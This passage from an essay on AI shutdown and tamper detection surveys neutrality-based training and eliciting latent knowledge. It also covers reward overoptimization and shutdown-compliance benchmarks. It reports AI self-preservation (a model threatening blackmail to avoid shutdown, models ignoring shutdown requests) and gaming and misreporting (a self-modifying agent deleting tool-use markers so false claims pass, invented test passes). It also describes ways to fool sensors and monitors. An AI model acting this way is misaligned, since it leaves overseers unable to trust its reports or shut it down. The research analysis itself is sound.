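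Thornley isn't very worried by this, since such an attempt will almost certainly fail. He also expects evidence about the agent's power to matter less than evidence about whether people will let it continue, which favours allowing shutdown. As further protection, people could train the agent to have at least a weak aversion to resisting, or pledge to stop trading with agents they notice resisting. Both measures need somebody to recognise resistance, but not in every case, because they only supplement an existing incentive.

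### Labelling the moment of shutdown

Designers can't simply write Neutrality+ into a neural network. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) use a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). An agent earns less each time it repeats a trajectory length, so it learns to mix long and short trajectories.

As Thorstad describes the experiments, agents collected coins in small grids and could press a button to make the game longer. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the available lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a split of 90% to 10% scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. They measured usefulness as the number of coins an agent collected divided by the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents scored close to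 the maximum on both measures.

Calculating this reward requires the length of each trajectory, and therefore the time at which the agent shut down. In a grid simulation, this time is known exactly. For an agent in wider use, Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal. His example is a rubbish-collecting robot that will receive the signal at step 5 whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road now, it has a 50% chance of earning 4 and a 50% chance of a collision that leaves it with nothing, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it earns 3. The collision wouldn't count as shutdown, so all the trajectories have the same length and the robot waits because the average is higher.

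By the same definition, the robot has a reason to avoid an operator who cuts its power without sending the signal, just as it has a reason to avoid a car. Hudson's agent similarly has a reason to disable a channel that nobody designated. Each of Thornley's several ways of shutting the agent down has to deliver a signal that training labelled as shutdown.

An agent given a labelled signal doesn't need to tell a genuine press from a false one, because it stops for both and won't give anything up to cause or prevent either. But it can gain from a wrong label during training, even when the signal itself is recorded accurately. Suppose the agent receives the signal at step 2, but its work continues until step 5 because a program it started earlier keeps collecting coins. If the training process records a length of 2 but counts all the coins, the agent looks unusually useful for a short trajectory,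 and the reward reinforces leaving such programs running.

### Successors of a neutral agent

An agent's lack of preference about its own shutdown doesn't automatically extend to its helpers. Thornley argues that the easiest way for an AI to make a helper is to copy itself, and an exact copy would also be neutral. To make a capable helper that wasn't neutral, the agent would probably have to set up a training process, and would then have trouble getting the helper to do what the agent wanted. He also thinks people could monitor and train against the creation of such helpers much more easily than against every possible form of resistance.

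This reduces what people have to detect if the helpers come from a large training run. A simple program that ignores the shutdown signal is harder to spot and may be all the agent needs. The agent's incentive to build a helper depends on whether it values what happens after its own shutdown. In Thornley's examples, the agent counts only paperclips made before its shutdown, so a helper's later work adds nothing. If training produced an agent that also valued later paperclips, a helper that meant one fewer paperclip before shutdown but five more afterwards would be worth building however long the agent ran, and neutrality would not prevent the agent from building it.

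Thornley also describes a helper that a neutral agent would build even though the count ends at shutdown. The agent is waiting for a coin toss. If it loses, it will earn nothing more but will certainly run until the later of two shutdown times. If it wins, there is an 80% chance that people shut it down at the earlier time, and it earns $3 if they don't. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown after a win, which cuts the chance of early shutdown from 80% to 20%.

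The robot doesn't change what the agent earns if shutdown comes early. But it raises the share of late shutdowns that follow a win from about 17% to about 44%, which raises the agent's expected total given a late shutdown from $2.50 to about $3.33. The agent therefore builds the robot, and with equal weights it would pay about 40 cents for it. The agent in the 2015 model built an arm to press its button after a loss for much the same reason.

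Thornley doesn't expect this to cause serious trouble, because the agent would have to be able to commit itself or a helper in advance, and doing so uses resources. After the coin has landed, the agent has no reason to resist. He also says that neutral agents might change their own preferences, because they violate one of the standard axioms of rational choice and somebody might be able to exploit this to extract money from them through a series of trades. He expects them to make the change in whatever way uses the fewest resources, which would probably be easy to see.

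POST therefore greatly reduces what designers must detect. They have to label the agent's own shutdown correctly, but they don't have to define manipulation. People still have to notice when one of the agent's helpers is disobedient, and the coin-toss robot shows that neutrality alone can give the agent a reason to build such a helper.

### A narrower shutdown problem

How much this matters depends on what people require of a shutdown mechanism. Thorstad sets aside honesty, the repair of safety measures and control over later versions of the system, and considers only whether an agent accepts shutdown. He asks for an agent that, in specified circumstances, shuts down on request and doesn't try to prevent such requests, and that otherwise pursues its goals competently. He is most concerned with circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

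He replaces the button with a request, which people may make in any form. This makes the problem more realistic but the detector harder to build, since an agent can read a signal on a wire more reliably than it can recognise a request. The restriction to catastrophes needn't add a second detector, because an agent that obeyed every request would also obey during a catastrophe. The agent would need to tell catastrophes from other circumstances only if its designers wanted it to refuse some requests.

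Thorstad also drops the requirement that the agent not cause a shutdown request. He doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This is reasonable for an agent that discovers a fault in itself and tells its operators, but it doesn't justify the behavior of the AI with the disturbing pictures, which aims to be shut down whether or not anything is wrong.

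Thorstad's paper also bears on whether an agent could recognise a kind of request it had never met. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in its training situations. In a new situation, each such function that favours shutdown has equally likely counterparts that favour staying on, so they concluded that an agent could be very likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. If he is right, a detector trained on examples should cope with many new cases too. But the albino snake is an ordinary new case, so his example doesn't show that a detector would cope with cases an agent picks out because the detector gets them wrong.

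Thorstad's main objection to POST is how much performance an agent loses under it. In a grid where pressing a button gives the agent time to reach more coins, a neutral agent still presses it only about half the time, however many extra coins it could reach. He thinks this is a lot to give up for protection against a danger that, in his view, nobody has yet shown to be likely. He accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations. In one experiment, for example, Claude 4 threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. But he thinks this falls well short of evidence that models would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

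Neutrality also rules out some of the behaviour Thorstad wants to allow. Like an agent with causal indifference, a POST agent won't take time away from its task to report a serious fault in itself if the report's only effect would be an earlier shutdown. Designers could give the agent a separate reason to report faults, but they would then have to tell true warnings from false alarms that the agent raised to earn credit.

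## Trying to build the detector: eliciting latent knowledge and measurement tampering

Designers of Thornley's agent don't have to define manipulation, but people still have to notice a disobedient helper. Most of the other proposals need somebody to notice much more. People are poor detectors when they can't follow the agent's plans, so some researchers have looked for evidence of tampering inside the AI. An AI that can predict what a doctored camera will show must somehow represent the doctoring. If designers could read that representation, they would have a detector whose information grew with the AI's.

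Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. They call knowledge latent if a model uses it to make predictions but doesn't report it.

### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI runs a vault full of sensors and machinery and has to protect a diamond from thieves. Part of the AI takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI searches for actions whose footage they rate highly.

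Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another lets him take the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage looks the same in both cases, so both sequences get the same rating.

To predict the footage from the second plan, the predictor has to work out that the picture will be there. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer is no, the raters can reject the plan without understanding how it works.

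Extra cameras would also help, since a plan would have to fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough AI might get around any number. They also think it's dangerous to have an AI searching for ways to fool its owners while the owners keep adding cameras. Soares and colleagues objected to penalties for manipulation for similar reasons.

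### Two reporters with the same training record

Designers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does, and reward the reporter for agreeing with those people. At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training.

The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond's position and turns it into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage, and gives that as its answer.

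| Case | What people would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| The thief hides the theft behind a crooked photograph | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| The thief hides the theft behind a perfect image | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Only the first three cases can appear in training with correct labels, and the reporters always agree on those. They disagree only when people would be wrong, which is when people need the reporter. If some labels are mistaken, training favors the human simulator. Suppose people mislabel 10 cases out of 10,000. The human simulator copies all ten mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator answers those ten correctly and is marked wrong.

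A shutdown button raises the same difficulty. The operators of a chemical plant might watch a pressure gauge and press the button if the reading is too high, while the AI considers a plan that would freeze the gauge at a safe value. If the operators ask whether the pressure will stay safe, a direct translator answers no, but a human simulator answers yes because operators looking at the gauge would believe that. The simulator would pass every test that the operators could grade correctly but miss every successful deception. The AI would still gain from freezing the gauge, and the simulator would falsely reassure the operators whenever the gauge did.

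### Better data and cheaper answers

Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe even one plausible case in which it fails. Such a case means the strategy is not guaranteed to work, but ordinary training might still produce a direct translator.

One strategy is to collect harder training cases. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool observers, and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and decides nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

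The strategy fails against a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter also gets a perfect score in training, but it fails later, when the AI exploits something people don't understand, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. Designers could have other AI systems teach people about transistors first. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to use such facts may take much less computing power than explaining them, so the explanations might always lag behind what the AI can exploit.

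Another strategy leaves the data unchanged and penalises the reporter for the computation it uses. A human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning to answer each question, whereas a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. If the reasoning takes 1,000 steps and the lookup takes 50, the penalty favours the translator.

But the lookup may get longer as the predictor grows. A predictor that tracks trillions of separate quantities may have no single entry for the diamond, and the translator might need 5,000 steps to piece one together. Simulating a person would still take about 1,000, so the penalty would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find this failure more hopeful than the others, because reproducing human reasoning doesn't always take so little computation. Designers might find training questions that make simulation take more computation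 than translation, though the report doesn't supply any.

In 2021, Paul Christiano put the chance that some strategy works in every case at perhaps 50%.

### Why designers have to trust some of the sensors

Four years before the vault report, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that data alone cannot solve a related problem. Their agents learn from rewards. Each state of the world has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the agent's sensor reports. A corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

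Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true rewards from the start. They prove a no-free-lunch theorem that if any pattern of reward corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

A robot that can either stand in the shower or bake cakes shows where the half comes from. Its sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes. Either the sensor is right, or it reports the opposite of the truth and the robot should be baking. Both explanations fit every reading the robot will ever get. If it spends a share p of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − p per step under the first explanation and p under the second, so its worst-case loss is at least 0.5, half of what the worst possible robot loses. The proof extends this to any environment by pairing it with one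 that gives the same readings but has good and bad swapped.

Another theorem shows that designing an agent to treat its readings only as evidence about the true reward may not help, even if very few states are corrupt. With 100 states that the designers can't vouch for, such an agent can have an average regret of 0.99 out of a possible 1. It settles on whichever reading seems the best sign of high true reward, and that reading may come from a corrupt state.

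In ordinary reward learning, the agent learns the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, so it has nothing to check a false reading against. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

This can restore a guarantee. Let q be the largest number of states that could be corrupt. Provided the agent can move freely around its environment, it can learn every true reward if each state meets one of two conditions:

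- The agent can learn the state's reward from a place that the designers know to be safe from corruption.
- The agent can learn it from more than 2q places.

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most 10 places can be corrupt, 21 sources are enough, because at least 11 of them must be right. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero over time.

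For the chemical plant, the first condition might mean an inspector with her own gauge, in a building the AI can't affect. The second is harder to meet because q has to cover every state the AI could bring about, including those in which it has rigged the sensors. If the AI can send the same forged report to 21 inspectors, their agreement is no better evidence than one inspector's opinion.

The assumption behind the vote also suits some faults better than others. Everitt and colleagues consider it natural for faulty senses, which depend on where the agent is, but think that irrational humans and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. Manipulation causes mistaken evaluations, so the theorem gives more support to a second check on the wire from the shutdown button than to a second opinion from someone the AI can also talk to.

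Without independent feedback, an agent can reduce the harm by optimising less. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among all the states with high observed reward, instead of going to the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06, as long as it can stay in any state and high true rewards are common. This addresses the search problem that recurs in these proposals, because an agent that doesn't seek the highest score is less likely to end up in a state the detector gets wrong. But designers still need to know that these errors are rare among the states it chooses from.

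### The measurement tampering benchmark

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied the vault problem experimentally. They define measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements so that a bad outcome looks like a good one. They built four text datasets, each with a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where some are wrong. When all the measurements look good, an example is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if it isn't.

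| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a diamond in a list | Shine, hardness and printed description | The program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and overwrites the other two checks |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI forges the website and the records |
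| Text properties | A text meets the last condition on a list, which triggers three changes to it | Positive emotion, predictions and film references in the changed text | Other conditions on the list trigger similar changes |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | The results of test cases | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

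The researchers wrote or generated the examples themselves and did not train an AI to tamper. For the stories, they used the language model GPT-4 to judge both what an auditor would find and whether the AI had really made the money.

The trusted part resembles the safe states of Everitt and colleagues, except that a safe state gives the agent correct information about the doubtful states, while the trusted examples contain no information about which untrusted examples are fake. A detector trained on the trusted examples therefore has to generalise correctly.

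Roger and colleagues trained small language models (up to 7 billion parameters) to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn these predictors into detectors without using the true outcomes of the untrusted examples. The simplest baseline was to train a model on the trusted examples alone and hope it would generalise. Most of the other techniques used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input.

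Probing for evidence of tampering starts from cases where the measurements disagree. If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty pedestal, somebody has probably interfered with a camera. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such cases, hoping it would also detect tampering that had falsified every measurement. A second technique looked for positive examples that seemed unlike the trusted ones, guessing that fakes would differ from them more than real positives would. A third removed from the model's activations the information about whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on what was left. A fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, left some untrusted examples out of part of the training so that the model would be less likely to connect signs of tampering with a positive verdict.

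They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They also trained detectors on the true outcomes, which designers wouldn't have in practice, and treated those detectors' scores as the best achievable.

On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat the simple baselines. On the stories, the probing techniques beat the baselines and exclusion fine-tuning did badly. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real positives. The paper's results section says that no technique came close to the best achievable result on either dataset, but its discussion says that the best techniques almost matched it on both.

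The other two datasets were harder. Probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines on text properties but fell well short of the best achievable performance. On function correctness, no technique beat the baselines, and a large gap remained. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether these results came from a real weakness in the techniques or an unrealistic feature of the datasets. Failed tampering attempts don't leave strong evidence in either dataset, and the most promising technique depends on such evidence.

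Roger and colleagues argue that we should expect that evidence in reality. An AI that hacks one of two cameras leaves footage that doesn't match, whereas an honest plan that goes wrong shows a bad outcome on both. But an AI that loses reward whenever its measurements disagree will learn to avoid partial tampering, so the detector may run out of examples. They suggest that people could stage some, or train a version of the AI to tamper somewhere safe.

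Evidence of tampering also doesn't show who did it. If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI protects them, a detector may flag the AI's plan even though the operators should approve it. A detector for tampering with a shutdown button could likewise raise a false alarm against an AI that had just defended the button.

Roger and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the experiment selected for examples that get past the detector. The scores therefore measure how well detectors catch ordinary fakes, not how well they would do against an agent that searches for fakes they miss.

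### Looking for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to detect tampering without examples of it. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, 2022) again uses the vault example. On trusted footage, the normal reason the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond is that the diamond is there. The designers look for an explanation of this kind in the predictor's calculations, then check whether it still accounts for the prediction on a new plan. If it doesn't, they flag the plan. Nobody has to list the ways of fooling a camera, or even understand the explanation, as long as a program can test whether it applies.

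The program would need a precise definition of an explanation, and of when two cases have the same explanation. On Filan's (2023) AI alignment podcast, Mark Xu discussed an attempt to provide this by formalising heuristic arguments in mathematics. He and Filan also discussed how an anomaly in a network relates to bad behaviour. An anomaly can easily occur without bad behaviour. For example, a harmless plan may be the first to use a new type of lock, and the predictor's calculations will look unusual for that reason alone.

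Bad behaviour can also have a normal explanation. A reader of Christiano's post thought the important cases look more like an AI "wanting to do things for unusual reasons". Even such a case may not show up as an anomaly, because an AI that behaves well in training so that people will release it, and then turns on them, may have acted for the same reason throughout. Detecting measurement tampering avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns why the camera shows a diamond, not why the AI chose the plan.

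Researchers have since tried anomaly detectors on language models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* studied the vault problem in models trained to behave oddly in certain contexts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many detectors on such models. The detectors compared a model's internal features in a test setting with those in its training setting and flagged large differences, so that people could investigate or discard the training signals involved. Some separated normal from anomalous cases very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The paper concludes that such methods may suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

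The rarity of shutdown is also a problem for an anomaly detector. If an AI has run for a thousand days and its operators have never pressed the button, the first genuine press is an anomaly. A detector that vetted presses might reject it in the emergency the button was meant for. Using the detector to vet the AI's plans would be safer, because a false alarm would only delay some work.

### What a working detector would provide

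If someone trained a direct translator that answered every clear factual question as accurately as the predictor's information allowed, several of the earlier proposals could use it. Nayebi's truthfulness score could measure how well the assistant's messages match the translator's answers. Hudson's operators could ask it whether an update would come from them or from a thief with their credentials. Carey and Everitt's human would have more accurate information when deciding whether to stop the agent.

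It would also help with Armstrong's robot operator case, in which an AI replaces the person at the button with a machine. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to tell whether a person looks the same as yesterday because nothing has happened to her or because a lookalike has taken her place. Designers would not need a complete definition of the operator to ask whether somebody had replaced her.

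The reporter wouldn't supply a definition of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues limit it to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer, and they expressly leave the concept of corrigibility to others. Their example shows roughly where the limit falls. If Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, people assume he learned and remembers it. If a tiny machine in his brain produced the answer, the reporter should not attribute it to his schooling. But if Bob picks 7 as a random number and tiny machines influenced the choice in a way that looks random, the reporter may attribute the choice to chance, because people have no detailed account of such choices for that answer to contradict.

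An operator's decision to leave an AI running can fall on either side of that limit. If the AI has wired a device into her brain, the usual explanation of her decision is clearly false. But suppose the AI used its predictor to try out a thousand honest-sounding conversations, then had the one after which she leaves it running. The ordinary explanation, that she listened and was persuaded, would then be true. If asked, the reporter could reveal that the AI had compared the conversations, but someone would still have to decide whether that counts as manipulation. The operators would also have to think of the right questions, since a correct answer can leave out as much as a true message from Nayebi's assistant can.

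The reporter also would not provide a guarantee once the AI had modified itself. A direct translator depends on details of the predictor it was trained with. It might read the diamond's position by comparing two particular quantities, and if an update moves them, its answers become meaningless. A human simulator needs only the actions and the predicted footage, so it keeps giving plausible answers as long as the update leaves those in the same form. Self-modification can therefore break the honest reporter while the misleading one still works. A successor with a different predictor raises the same problem.

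The operators could train a new reporter after each change, but they would need an answer before the change, while the old predictor was still running. They could ask the old reporter what the modified AI would do in a particular emergency, and it could report whatever the old predictor had computed about that. The reporter couldn't certify every possible successor for all time, since no program can. If the old predictor had never computed how the modified AI would respond to the button, the reporter would have no latent knowledge to elicit.

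## Detectors under pressure: tests with trained and self-modifying systems

In some experiments, training or repeated self-modification pushes a system towards a high score while researchers check separately whether the score is still accurate. This is closer to the case of an agent that gains from a detector's misses than the measurement tampering benchmark is, since the benchmark's examples didn't come from such an agent. Most of these experiments study scores for the quality of a model's answers, but a learned tampering score could fail in the same way.

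### A score that rises while quality falls

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A tampering detector could be used the same way. People would label examples as tampering or harmless, a network would learn from the labels to score the agent's behavior for tampering, and training would reward the agent for low scores.

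Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such a score fails. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

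They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell. These formulas fit the gold score, measured from its starting value:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

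Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, when d is 2.5. This means picking the answer with the highest proxy score from about 1,400. With more answers to choose from, the gold score of the chosen answer falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

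Because the gold score fell, the proxy must have made errors beyond independent, well-behaved noise. If that noise were the only difference between the two scores, optimisation would waste some effort on it, but the gold score would still rise. For example, if the noise varied as much as the gold score, an answer that the proxy rated 2 points above average would be expected to have a gold score 1 point above average.

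Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make it exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is some evidence that a more capable model will not always find more of a detector's errors, though it comes from only two model sizes.

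For a tampering score, the curve suggests that training could reduce real tampering at first and later increase it, while the detector's score kept improving. Designers would want to stop when real tampering was lowest, but they couldn't identify that point from the score. Gao and colleagues could identify the best point in their experiments only because they had a gold model. Their formulas might help designers predict it, but the formulas were fitted to preferences between answers, not to tampering. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect, so designers can't use the formulas to calculate how many labelled examples of tampering they would need.

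### When the true score levels off

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's comparisons as the measure of true quality. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes.

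However, optimising an imperfect score doesn't always make results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The errors matter if they favour the behaviour that optimisation selects. In one case the paper describes, a prompt change raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected vocabulary, without making the system any more precise at identifying defects.

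In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against two proxies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. They used the average of two larger reward models as the true score. After 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score came without a matching gain in the true score. The true score mostly levelled off, never falling more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

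Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. Consistent with this, a run with a weaker penalty lost 0.067 standard deviations of true quality, while runs with stronger penalties lost at most 0.007. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. For a tampering detector, these results support limiting how far training can change the agent, but this limit doesn't help if the agent was already tampering when training began.

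Models trained against the two proxies also developed different faults. Neither proxy checked facts, but the Qwen proxy rewarded confident details. Models trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of tests that asked about nonexistent studies, laws and companies, up from 83% and 95% before training. The Llama proxy rewarded answers that looked diligent. Models trained against it invented details in only 17% and 30% of tests, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

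Both proxies also scored an answer about the same whether or not it repeated a user's mistake. Training didn't make models more likely to repeat such mistakes, because repeating them brought no extra reward. Similarly, an agent probably wouldn't exploit a tampering detector's misses unless it had something to gain from tampering.

### Audits during training

Wang and colleagues also tested random audits. An audit replaced an answer's proxy score with its true score and imposed a fine if the proxy had overrated the answer by more than a set tolerance. They varied the chance of an audit and reduced the fine in proportion as audits became more likely, which kept the expected fine constant. When the chance rose from 2% to 20%, judges preferred the trained model's answers about 4 percentage points more often. Rare audits with severe fines barely improved on having no audits.

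In the simplest economic model of punishment, rare and frequent audits should deter equally if the expected fine is the same. But a model in training learns from the scores it receives, and when audits are rare, nearly all of those scores come from the faulty proxy. Frequent audits also give the model more true scores, which may explain part of their advantage.

Another kind of audit checked any answer that one proxy rated much higher than the other did, treating the gap as suspicious. Per audit, this worked no better than checking answers at random. Slightly more answers than expected also scored just below the threshold for an audit, and Wang and colleagues call this excess a first sign that models learn to evade a rule they can anticipate. The auditor in these experiments always knew the true score, but a false report that fools a tampering detector might also mislead a person auditing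 for tampering.

### A self-modifying agent and its markers

Training a language model doesn't change the reward model that scores it, because the two are separate. But an agent that rewrites its own code may also change the evidence that a detector needs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model plus software that lets it read, write and run code. The language model stays fixed, but the agent can rewrite the software. The system tests each new version and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. It then chooses versions from the archive to modify themselves further, favoring high scorers. In the main experiment, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds.

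Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce the language model's false reports of tool use. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one log, its output included a report that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's software recorded a special marker whenever the agent really used a tool. A separate function then searched the model's own text for these markers, since one there would mean the model had imitated a call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for making no false claims. If it earned that point, it could earn another for using tools every time it called the language model. The agent couldn't see the checking functions while it was modifying itself.

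Over 150 rounds, one version reached an average score of 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and tried ways of dealing with false claims, such as deleting them from the output. Another version reached the maximum of 2 after two modifications, but the language model still made false claims. The check did not detect them because the agent had removed the markers from its records, despite an instruction not to change them.

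The agent left the checking functions unaltered and they still ran, but they relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the functions from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible. They give no rates for either condition.

The paper says the researchers "observed" the cheating but doesn't explain what first alerted them. They monitored changes to the code and kept an archive that traced each version to its ancestors. The paper prints the change that removed the markers, and comments in the new code describe it as a move to a more structured format. A programmer might have made the same change just to tidy up the records, so the episode doesn't show that the agent set out to defeat the check.

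The change is easy to identify for someone who reads the code and knows what the markers were for. It would be harder to find among thousands of changes, or if the evidence were spread across several places. Because the system is more likely to choose high-scoring versions as parents, a version that escapes detection is also more likely to have descendants, which may inherit the fault.

We can't estimate from this single case how often such failures occur, or conclude that every detector would fail against a self-modifying agent. A record of tool use kept outside the code the agent could edit would have survived this change. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest, much like Carey's shutdown module. The designers would still have to put everything the detector depended on inside that part.

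### What counts as resisting shutdown

Shutdown tests on language models usually record what a finished model does without training it against the test, so they provide less evidence about optimisation than the experiments above. But they also need a detector, since somebody has to decide which responses count as resistance.

As Thorstad describes the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, a model counted as resisting if it answered further maths problems after the point at which it should have shut down. This rule covers any method of staying on, including methods the researchers hadn't thought of. But it would not count a model that tried to block the shutdown and failed, or one that blocked it and then answered no further problems.

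The result depended heavily on the wording. Grok 4's rate of resistance fell only from 72% to 67% when the model was told that the instruction to allow shutdown applied even if it interfered with the current task. The rate fell to 2% when the model was told that the instruction took priority over all others. The DeepMind team also found that models stopped resisting when told why they were being shut down, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

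Thorstad adds that the tasks involved no serious harm and that most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one model. These points support his doubts about what such results imply for catastrophes. But because wording affects how models respond, a developer who tests only one wording could badly misjudge how a model will respond to another.

ShutdownMod tests wording more systematically. Biyani and colleagues gave seven models six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks or sessions, for a planned total of 63,000 tests. Fixed rules, rather than a language model judge, decided whether a response was non-compliant. A response usually counted as non-compliant if it postponed or refused the shutdown, or proposed more work on the task. Another AI model labelled the reasons the models gave, but its labels didn't affect the non-compliance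 rates.

Overall, models failed to comply with 0.8% of signed requests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in recordings of real developers at work. Rates varied widely within these averages. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 27.5% of requests when the stated reason was a production emergency, but only 2.3% when the stated reason was that the task had been cancelled.

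Without signatures, the differences were even larger. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 failed to obey 70% of requests that cited a nearly exhausted computing budget, compared with 4% of those from a human overseer. On SWE-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to obey 38% of the budget requests and at most 2% of any other kind. Some models took the budget request as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3, for example, wrote that it needed to apply its fix before the budget ran out. The scoring rules count this as non-compliance whether the model misunderstood the order or chose to defy it.

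### How the scoring changes the rates

The two sets of runs also used different rules for counting non-compliance. In the runs without signatures, every response that failed to register a stop counted as non-compliant. In the runs with signatures, a response that neither stopped nor met the rules for non-compliance went into a separate category. The table applies the stricter standard to both sets of Terminal-Bench runs.

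| Model | Reported non-compliance, signed requests | No stop registered, signed requests | No stop registered, unsigned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
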